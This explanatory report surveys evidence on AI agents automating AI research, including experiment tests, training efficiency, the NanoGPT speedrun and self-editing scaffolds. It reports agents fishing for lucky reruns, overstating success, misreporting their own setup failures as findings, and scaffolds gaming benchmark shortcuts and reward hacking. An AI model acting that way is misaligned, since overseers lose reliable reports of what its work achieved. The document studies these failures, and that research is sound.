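Models are strongest when someone else has set the goal and decided how to score it. In Anthropic's standard test of speeding up training code, for instance, Mythos Preview far exceeded what a skilled person achieves in a working day. Much of the other evidence about experiments comes from OpenAI and concerns how much its researchers use agents.

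OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that until June, agents in the company's research organisation ran for less time in total than its people worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. These totals count unsuccessful work the same as successful work.

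The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August. OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown considerably, and more compute allows more experiments with or without agents. A decline in requests for help is perhaps better evidence that agents were saving time. Several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

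OpenAI's July figure, the hundredfold rise in coding inference's share of research compute, has the same weakness as the other usage figures. The Decoder reports that agents' use of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, grew only about 22-fold over the same six months. If the two figures cover the same uses and the company's total compute did not shrink, each token must have come to need at least 4.5 times as much compute, perhaps because staff had moved to larger models. OpenAI acknowledges that neither figure measures research progress directly.

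The same scarce chips could run experiments, so a large shift towards agents still suggests that OpenAI's managers and researchers value the help, though they could be wrong about that, as METR's developers were. OpenAI did not regard the models as automated researchers at that point. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), also from July, put none of the three new models at the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. By September OpenAI was claiming an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

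That direction still takes effort. When agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they needed at least one human intervention more than half the time. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. This is limited evidence that people make the decisions, because a decision takes far fewer words than a program. Planning would probably be a small fraction of the agents' output even if they made every decision at OpenAI.

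### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested judgement more directly. Its staff searched real research sessions from January to March 2026 and found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a direction that sent the work off course before it recovered. They showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. The judge preferred the model's step 51 per cent of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64 per cent of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

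The researcher was known to have chosen badly at these moments, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of being judged better. Anthropic acknowledges this and treats the test as a way to compare models with one another. To check the judge, staff repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well. The judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20 per cent of these cases, which suggests it was not simply favouring Claude's answers.

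Together, the two results give a rough idea of how far the models were from replacing the researcher. Suppose every decision is either a detour or a strong move, and a fraction *d* are detours. The model then has the better suggestion in 0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*) of cases. This exceeds one half only if *d* is above 0.68, so the researcher would have to take a detour at more than two thirds of decisions. A model like this could still be useful as a second opinion if the researcher can tell when to follow its suggestions.

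The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is encouraging, but with 129 moments the margin of error on each figure is about eight or nine points. The choices were also small, made within an investigation that someone had already judged worth doing. Anthropic's agents have since run a whole project on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, but people picked the problem and wrote the scoring rule.

### Shadow evaluations

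Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test agents on research with no ready-made score. They found two teams whose papers were under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and not yet public. They gave an agent each paper's central question, and at least one member of that paper's team graded its work. Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation*. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

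One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a tabular model no longer resembles its training data. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. For each paper, it had six days, $3,000 of inference, further credits for experiments, and open web access.

Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. On a scale from 1 to 6, the graders gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

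The agents' first ideas were good, and both graders had started with similar hypotheses themselves. But the agents tested their ideas poorly. They tried the most ambitious one first, on small or artificial datasets, dropped it when the result was disappointing, and then did the same with something less ambitious. On the persona question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed, which its grader, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

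The agents could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the paper, and in about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but mixed them with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed better data or a new approach. Both stopped with more than half of their inference budget unused. Kirgis and colleagues can't say whether the reviewer judged papers well, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

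Two papers make a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. These biases could explain a harsh score for a decent paper, but they are less likely to explain experiments that one grader found "bizarre". Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures. Before the runs, they had asked twelve collaborators for predictions. The median prediction gave a 30 per cent chance of a borderline acceptance or better, so rejection was not very surprising. Nine of eleven wrongly expected the agent to get stuck in errors it could not resolve.

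*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a similar test with a numerical score. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a post-training technique, with 3,000 hours of chip time each. It compared their techniques with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. But it also slowed training down, and over the same running time the part that counted achieved 15 per cent. Fable 5's technique achieved none of the gain.

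Both models presented their work as more successful than it was. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Kirgis and colleagues had looked for such cheating and found no significant amount; their agents had given up attractive claims too readily. The difference may come from the task, since a target score gives an agent something to inflate. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all the research of an agent that overstates its success carefully, which reduces the time saved.

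Reliability is a problem outside AI research too. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 papers in the computational and physical sciences. An AI judge checked each submission's integrity, including whether the reported numbers matched the recorded outputs and whether the described method matched the code. Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed, and none of those also met the requirements for completeness and scientific quality. The standard was strict, since one failed item failed a whole stage.

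### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The models in the shadow evaluations are no longer the best available. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six recent models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it sets for employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although they score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so an index built from benchmarks misses something that matters for this kind of work.

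In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings. Kirgis and colleagues had seen similar behaviour. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models performed at a contractor's level when analysing a data centre.

An earlier round tested six models on 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, define a score as the share of requirements the work meets, and say that only 100 per cent would justify handing the task over. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65 per cent. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22 per cent of runs could not return an answer. It then reported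 these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

An AI that scores 65 may be less than 65 per cent of the way to doing the job, because the requirements it hasn't met may be the hardest ones. The October test left out a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably at the first attempt and that Epoch AI has now partly automated. If testers keep removing tasks once models can do them, models will keep looking inadequate on the tests even as more work is automated.

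A model can fail every one of these tasks and still save its users a lot of time. Suppose a task takes an employee eight hours, but checking and repairing an AI's draft takes three. The employee works 2.7 times as fast with the draft, even though it was unacceptable. If the draft contains a mistake that looks like a result, as Astra's did, finding it might take seven hours, and the gain almost disappears. This is how Anthropic's staff can report a large uplift from models whose work outside graders reject, and why the uplift depends so much on whether errors are easy to see.

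How much the weakness in judgement slows AI progress depends on what kind of work produces that progress. Anthropic argues that ideas on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, which Claude does well. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research of the kind they tested. If Anthropic is right, agents that could not write an acceptable conference paper may still speed up most of the work that produces the next model.

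Anthropic's experience also suggests that judgement will matter more as the rest of research gets easier. The company reports that working with highly capable models has led staff to produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than it has the capacity to pursue, so someone has to decide which ones get computing power.

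## Cheaper training, faster code and AI-made training data

A company with more ideas than it can test can buy more chips or get more work out of the ones it has. AI can help with the second option by writing code that runs the same calculation faster, finding a training method that needs fewer calculations, or producing exercises that teach the next model something useful. The company can then do more research, even if the AI doesn't choose or interpret any experiments.

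### Compute times efficiency

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord writes the work that AI systems put into AI research as a product:

$$L = C \times A$$

Here *L* is AI labour, *C* is the compute a company devotes to it, and *A* is how efficiently the company's models turn compute into work. Suppose the company's chips can run 10,000 copies of a model as researchers. If engineers halve the compute each copy uses, the same chips can run 20,000. Doubling the number of chips would also double *L*, but it would cost far more than installing a better program on the existing ones. The company could also keep 10,000 copies and use half the chips for experiments, which may be wiser if the copies already propose more experiments than the chips can run.

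More efficient training increases *L* less directly. A method that halves the compute for a training run doubles algorithmic efficiency, but the finished model may need as much compute to run as before. The company gets more AI labour only if it uses the saved compute to run models. If final training runs take 10 per cent of its research compute, as estimated for OpenAI in 2024, halving their compute frees 5 per cent of the total. The saving is much larger if the method also reduces the compute needed for experiments. Some methods achieve the same ability with a smaller model, which takes less compute to train and to run.

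Training now takes far fewer calculations, and the same hardware does them much faster. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. METR (2026) cites two analyses in which the number of calculations fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year, which would be 27-fold to 41-fold over seven years. The remaining factor of roughly 17 to 26 would come from doing the calculations faster on the same hardware, for example by using less precise numbers.

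### A cheaper model or a more capable one

A company that learns to train more efficiently can make last year's model for less money, or spend the same amount and get a better one. The identity covers only the first choice, in which *L* grows because there are more copies of the AI, each no more intelligent than before. Ord therefore says that mathematical models built on the identity show a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards them as something of a lower bound, because a company can also make its AI more intelligent and would presumably choose the best mixture of the two.

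Extra copies of an AI agent are most useful for work that divides easily, such as trying hundreds of settings for a training run. They help less when every copy has the same weakness. If an agent gives up on a good idea after one disappointing test, a hundred copies may all do the same.

A more capable model can also save its users time. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Lowering the price of Opus 4.6 would have made the work cost less but might not have saved those hours.

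Sometimes a new model is both more capable and cheaper to use. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that the two models set new benchmark records, cost 20 per cent less per token than their predecessors and produced tokens up to 30 per cent faster. At the lower price, the same budget buys 25 per cent more tokens. The price cut is only a rough guide to Anthropic's own costs, since a company can also lower prices by accepting a smaller profit.

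### AlphaEvolve on Google's own systems

AlphaEvolve uses two Gemini models. The smaller, faster one proposes many changes to a program, and the larger one makes fewer but better suggestions. The programs that score best become examples in later prompts. The method works only where software can do the scoring, which it usually can when the goal is speed.

Google DeepMind reported in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that the system had found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule had been running for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide compute, which is a lot of chips for a company of Google's size. If AI research got its share, its *C* rose by about 0.7 per cent and stayed there, rather than rising by that much again the next year.

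The small gain from AlphaEvolve's matrix routine illustrates Amdahl's law. Making the routine 23 per cent faster cut its running time by about 19 per cent. If that shortened Gemini's whole training run by 1 per cent, the routine had taken up only about 5 per cent of the run, and even an instant version could not have saved more than that. AlphaEvolve also made one implementation of FlashAttention, a widely used routine in language models, up to 32.5 per cent faster. Google DeepMind says that optimising such routines now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

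A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of the company's infrastructure. In two days, it had found better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast temporary storage, which had previously taken people months. It had also made Google's Spanner database write 20 per cent less extra data to disk. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training, but it reports that the payments company Klarna had used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. AlphaEvolve has been available to everyone on Google Cloud since July.

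Klarna's gain was far larger than Google's, probably because Google's engineers had already spent years tuning Gemini's code. The amount AI can save depends heavily on how much optimization people have already done.

### Anthropic's code-speed test

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small language model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

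As Anthropic points out, the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the result doesn't mean that the company can train Claude 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more informative, but Anthropic had let the test run on whatever processor was available, which affected the timings. It re-ran the test on fixed hardware in June 2026, with about 30 attempts per model.

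| Model | Average speed-up in the re-run |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 3.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.67 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 60.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.64 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 69.61 |

Scores still rose rapidly after the correction, although the latest increase was modest. Opus 4.8 scored well below Opus 4.7 because it usually rated its result good enough after one more round of optimisation and stopped. Its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best, so the score partly reflects how long a model keeps optimising.

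Anthropic did not run its automated research tests on the later Mythos 5.1 because recent models had passed the highest human baselines on many of them. METR has had similar trouble, as the title of a November report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) shows: *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

### Karpathy's automated experiments

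In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released autoresearch, a system in which an agent edits a single file of training code. He started from code he had already tuned well. Schmid explains in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* that the agent trains a small model for exactly five minutes after each edit, keeps the change if the score improves and discards it otherwise. It runs about 12 experiments an hour.

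Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, training took 11 per cent less time. *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, gives the times as 2.02 hours before and 1.80 after.

Trying the changes on another model was an important check because, with 700 attempts, some changes will look good by luck, especially if every attempt uses the same test data. Some gains from one session did not reappear in the next, and Karpathy called them "fragile".

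Critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, a family of older methods that search automatically for good model designs and settings. He replied that those methods were far weaker, because his agent could write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up online. He expects every frontier laboratory to use swarms of agents to tune small models and then try the best ideas on larger ones.

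As Kahn notes, the agent was improving a much smaller model than itself. Its discoveries become part of a feedback loop only if they also work for training a model that can do research.

### What agents add to the NanoGPT speedrun

Small experiments sometimes improve large models. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a model with 124 million parameters to a fixed level of accuracy on eight chips as quickly as possible. According to METR, 77 records cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026. An early record introduced Muon, a new rule for adjusting a network during training, which the developers of the much larger Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted.

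Four of the improvements on the record list are each credited jointly to an AI agent and a person. METR's reviewer thought none of the four was deep, though they looked much like recent human entries. One of the agents noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

In July 2026, METR (2026) used the contest to compare agents with people on cost. It defined an agent's *expenditure horizon* as the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below this budget. METR estimated from interviews and an AI judge's reading of past entries that a person needs about 16 hours to make training 1 per cent faster, at a cost of roughly $2,500.

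Six models each worked alone from the March 2026 code. They had 32 chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including chip costs. METR then re-ran every claimed improvement at least 40 times. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 vanished, because those agents had mistaken random variation in training times for progress. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 per cent faster, with an expenditure horizon of $3,300. GPT-5.5 made it about 1 per cent faster, with a horizon of $2,300.

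At METR's rate, a person would have achieved Opus 4.8's gain for less than $4,000. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of most agents' costs. METR thinks a better set-up would have wasted less, but doubts it would have raised the maximum gain much. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. He described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and rejected some changes that worked only for this exact target.

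The dollar figures are quite uncertain. Opus 4.8's horizon rises to $14,400 if a 1 per cent gain costs $10,000 of human effort, and falls to $120 if it costs $1,000. METR tested agents working without human help, and a person using an agent might do better than either alone.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a more successful attempt on a different track of the contest, where entrants may change little except the rule for adjusting the network. Codex and Claude Code, the coding agents of OpenAI and Anthropic, made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990. But the agents built heavily on what human contestants had published. In one round where Prime Intellect accepted only new ideas, neither agent improved on the baseline.

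Newer models do much better. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* measures how much of the gap between the starting code and the human record each model closes. GPT-5.5 closed 8 per cent of the gap, Opus 4.8 39 per cent and Fable 5 82 per cent. METR's horizons from July are therefore probably too low for current models. The scores also imply that the human record had by then fallen to about 2,600 steps, so people were still ahead.

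### Training material made or graded by AI

Companies can also use AI output directly in training the next model. They do this partly because people are slow to write and grade training material, which is a reason to use AI whether or not data is scarce.

In *AI feedback*, a model grades answers. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic described an early version in *Constitutional AI* (2022). A model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to a list of principles, then trained on the rewritten answers. Next, a model used the principles to pick the better of two answers, and these choices provided the reward for reinforcement learning. People wrote the principles but did not have to label individual answers as harmful or harmless.

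This becomes harder when the grader is weaker than the model it is teaching. Anthropic measured how much weak supervision could close the gap between a weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, their method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

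*Synthetic data* is training material written by a model, such as practice problems, worked solutions or clearer versions of web pages. Training a different model on it is called *distillation*. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) compared distillation with reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts, using an open model with 32 billion parameters. The model scored 47 per cent on a difficult mathematics competition after reinforcement learning, and 73 per cent after training on solutions from R1, a much larger model. Distillation raises *A* because it lets a model reach the same ability with less compute to run it, but the smaller model usually remains weaker than its teacher.

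A *reinforcement-learning environment* is a task together with the tools for attempting it and a program that scores the attempt. AI can build these too. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) automatically introduced bugs into 128 open-source software projects, often with a language model, and kept the bugs that made the projects' own tests fail. This produced about 50,000 repair tasks. The method worked because breaking a program is much easier than fixing it, and the existing tests could score the repairs.

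### When a model can learn from its own output

A model can learn from material it wrote itself if checking an answer is easier than producing one. Suppose a model solves each problem in a set one time in ten. If it makes 20 attempts at each, it will find at least one correct solution to about 88 per cent of them. A reliable checker supplies the new information by picking out those solutions, and training on them makes the model more likely to succeed at the first attempt.

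DeepSeek-AI tested this at large scale with a model called R1-Zero. The company rewarded the model for correct final answers and for following a required format, and showed it no human-written solutions during this stage. The model's score on the same mathematics competition rose from about 16 per cent to over 70 per cent.

The checker has to be very reliable when problems are hard. If it wrongly accepts 5 per cent of bad answers and the model is right one time in ten, about 31 per cent of the accepted answers are wrong. If the model is right one time in a hundred, that share rises to 83 per cent, and training mostly teaches the model mistakes. An AI grader may also favour its own kind of work, as the models in Epoch AI's test did, and a successor trained on such preferences could learn to write in the same style instead of doing better work.

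Repeatedly training models on their predecessors' unchecked output tends to make them worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of language models, each on text from the one before. Rare material disappeared first, and the text later became repetitive. Sampling explains much of this. If a fact appears in one document in 10,000, a model that reproduces that frequency perfectly still has a 37 per cent chance of leaving it out of its next 10,000 documents. If it does, a successor trained only on those documents cannot recover the fact.

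Keeping the original data largely prevents this. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) analysed a simple statistical model in which each generation adds some error. If every generation trains only on the previous one's output, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the synthetic data accumulates alongside the original, each generation adds less error than the last (1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on), so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error. In their experiments, language models also stopped deteriorating when the old data was kept.

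AI-made exercises should therefore improve some research skills faster than others. A program can time a training run in minutes, but judging a choice of research direction takes longer. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic published in the model's system card, fits this pattern. The model did markedly better than Fable 5 on a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, but was still below expert level on an open-ended research task. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained the model specifically for tasks similar to the speedrun. METR also tentatively thinks that feedback in much of real AI research is scarcer and more expensive than in these tests.

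## Agents that rewrite their own scaffolding

An agent can improve without any change to its model's weights by rewriting its own scaffolding, the code it runs on, which researchers often call the *harness*. AI-made exercises, by contrast, improve an agent only after a company has trained a model on them. These agents also differ from AlphaEvolve, which improves programs that do other jobs.

### From proofs to test scores

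In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a program that can rewrite any part of itself. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the machine makes a change only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. The proof requirement rules out harmful changes, but also nearly all useful ones. For example, a new testing tool might help or confuse a coding agent, depending on the language model, and nobody knows how to prove which it will do.

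Later systems replaced the proof with a test. In the Self-Taught Optimizer (2023), as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes it, a program asks a language model for several better versions of itself and keeps the one that scores highest. The best-known successor is the *Darwin Gödel Machine* of Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025). It starts with one coding agent and repeats five steps:

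1. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. Show a language model the parent's log from a task it failed, and ask for a general improvement to the agent.
3. Have the parent make that change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. Run the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and on 50 or so more if it does well enough.
5. Add the new agent to the archive if it still works and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

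The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma(10(s-0.5))}{1+c}$$

where *s* is the share of tasks the agent solves, *c* is the number of working children it already has, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. An agent that solves 50 per cent of tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves 20 per cent, but it loses that advantage once it has nine children and the other has none. The search therefore keeps trying less successful agents. The line that led to the best agent included two drops in score.

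Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which took about two weeks and cost a significant amount in model fees. The share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real Python projects, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The starting agent was deliberately simple, which left a lot of room for improvement. It could only replace whole files, while later versions could change part of a file. Later versions could also attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt. The final agent was about as good as the best open agent that people had designed for SWE-bench, but not as good as the best closed ones.

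Later systems have scored higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists results of 56.7 and 78.3 per cent on a 60-task sample of SWE-bench, the second with the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. These systems used different models, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from better self-editing.

### Whether better agents make better edits

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tried a version in which the starting agent made every edit, and it reached only 39 per cent on SWE-bench. They argued that the full system did better because improvements compound: editing an agent is a coding task, so a better coding agent should be better at editing itself.

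*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) tested this with the system's public logs. If the argument is right, edits by high-scoring agents should add more to the score than edits by low-scoring ones. They did not, and the average gain fell by 2.1 points for every ten generations. A typical edit fixed about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six. Of 145 edits, 12 fixed the failure that had prompted them, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance.

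The score could still rise from 20 to 50 per cent because the edits varied widely. He estimates the standard deviation of their true effects at about 6.4 points. Five edits in a row, each one standard deviation above average, would add 32 points, and the archive lets the search build on such lucky edits. In a simulation where the average edit had no effect, the best agent typically reached 51 per cent. Luck and selection are therefore enough to explain the result, although other factors may have contributed.

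Self-editing did have one clear advantage: it produced a working agent in 49 per cent of attempts on SWE-bench, compared with 33 per cent when the starting agent made the edits. The starting agent also got worse at producing working agents as its descendants became less like it, while the self-editing agents got better. The self-editing agents' success rate began at 43 per cent, so even raising it to 100 per cent would give only 2.3 times as many working agents per attempt.

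The logs can't settle the matter, partly because a strong agent has fewer failures left to fix, so an equally skilled edit would add less to its score. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* by separating the model that edits from the model that does the tasks. Seven models, from the small Qwen3.5-9B to Claude Opus 4.6, each edited the scaffolds of the same three agents. On each of three benchmarks, the average gains from the best and worst editors differed by at most 3.1 points. On one benchmark, Qwen3.5-9B's edits added 3.8 points and Opus 4.6's added 2.3.

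Most of those edits were to written instructions, and a stronger model might have a larger advantage in rewriting an agent's code. But Opus 4.6 is far better than Qwen3.5-9B at the tasks themselves, and its edits were almost no better. A scaffold that makes an agent better at its tasks may likewise do little to make it better at improving scaffolds.

### Editing the method of improvement

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent can change its own code but not the procedure that proposes changes. Chen and colleagues report the criticism that such systems are rigid where they most need to be flexible. *Hyperagents*, by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), makes the procedure for proposing changes editable too. Each agent has one part that does tasks and another that improves agents, and the second part can rewrite both. The commercial language models stayed fixed, as did the rules for scoring agents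 and choosing which ones become parents.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues first ran the system on predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and on designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then moved the resulting agents to grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Each improver had 50 attempts to produce a better grader and could not change itself during them. The evolved improvers typically raised the grader's accuracy from zero to 63 per cent, while the original improver typically produced no gain. Moving only the improver to the new task produced a gain of 62 points, compared with 10 points from moving only the part that does tasks.

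This is the clearest evidence that an agent can become better at improving agents, not only at its test tasks. The evolved improvers had written tools for recording past scores and notes about which changes had worked, which are useful in any field. However, the starting graders scored zero because their answers were in the wrong format, so part of the 63 points came from learning to format answers correctly.

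Most of the head start from the learned skill also disappeared with time. In a longer test of 200 rounds, in which the improvers could keep editing themselves, the agents that had moved from other jobs reached 64 per cent and those starting from scratch reached 61, a difference that could easily be chance.

*MetaSkill-Evolve* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combined the two kinds of editing while keeping the model, Gemma-4 31B, fixed. A fast loop edits the agent's written instructions for a task, and a slower one edits the instructions for diagnosing failures and proposing changes. On two question-answering benchmarks, the full system added 23.5 and 16.1 points to the plain model's score on new questions. The slower loop accounted for 6.4 and 8.1 of those points. On a third benchmark, where the model's score was already close to perfect, the total gain was only 1.9 points.

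### Gains that come from the test

An agent's score can also rise because its scaffold has adapted to quirks of the benchmark. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined 21 statistically significant gains. They gave each original scaffold as much compute as its successor, and removed any shortcuts in the successor that worked only on that benchmark. On average, shortcuts explained 54 per cent of the gain and extra compute explained 14 per cent. Better design can account for at most the remaining 32 per cent, because some shortcuts may have gone undetected.

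Some scaffolds raised their scores through blatant shortcuts. In one mathematics benchmark, 21 of the 35 questions used for the search had an option saying that another option was correct but "a stronger result can be proven". That option was the right answer all 21 times, and three editing systems learned to pick it. In one of these systems, Claude Opus 4.8 edited its own scaffold, and the 49-point gain came entirely from shortcuts. In a simulated household, Opus 4.8 edited the scaffold of a very small model until it completed every task in the search set. The final scaffold was a 503-line program of fixed rules that never called the model.

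New questions do not always expose the problem, because they can contain the same quirk. One evolved agent answered all 53 new questions that included the telltale option, but only 22 of the 71 others. On SWE-bench, most of the gains for weaker models held up under both checks, but two of the five improved agents did worse than the original on new tasks.

Gains from extra attempts can also be mistaken for gains from better design. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared scaffold editing with trying each task five times. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, repeated attempts solved 82 per cent when tests could identify a successful attempt. Five rounds of scaffold editing solved 79 per cent, even when a success in any round counted. On tasks that the editor had not seen, the average score was 63.2 per cent both before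 and after editing.

The same researchers found large gains on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar video games that come without instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed scaffold and 77.5 when it could rewrite its memory, skills and tools as it played. It wrote tools for exploring and understanding the games, including some that compared successive frames. A plain command line is enough for most Terminal-Bench tasks, so better tools matter less there. AI research is closer to the games in its need for new tools, but its feedback is rarely as quick or detailed. Each scaffold also adapted to the one game it was scored on, so these gains may not carry over to other work.

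AI research tasks are the most relevant tests for this feedback loop. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes AIDE², a research agent that edits its own code, tests the new versions on these tasks, and keeps those that do best on evaluations hidden from the agent. In eight days it found seven successive improvements, including a new way to search for solutions and a memory that compresses earlier work. On four benchmarks that the loop had not used, its best version matched or beat a strong research agent built by people.

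*From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that AIDE² also did less *reward hacking*, which means raising a score without properly doing the task. The rate fell from 55 to 32 per cent. Hidden evaluations are a sensible defence against the shortcuts that Ding and colleagues found, but 32 per cent is still high.

### When the faults run out or the model changes

Ord expects loops that leave the model unchanged to level off, and a small experiment by He suggests how this could happen. Qwen3-4B, a small model, revised its own instructions over eight rounds. In one set of runs, the starting instructions included a deliberately bad rule to round the results of calculations to the nearest ten. The model removed the rule's effect, and its accuracy on new questions rose by about 14 points. Without the planted rule, revision produced almost no gain. A stronger model might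 find subtler faults to correct, but it may also need less help from its scaffold.

Lin and colleagues found that edited scaffolds added up to 19.3 points on SWE-bench for the mid-sized Qwen3-235B but only 2.6 for the much stronger Opus 4.6. The weakest model, Qwen3-32B, gained only 4.4 points, probably because it often failed to load or follow the new instructions. If future models are stronger, more of them may gain as little as Opus 4.6 did.

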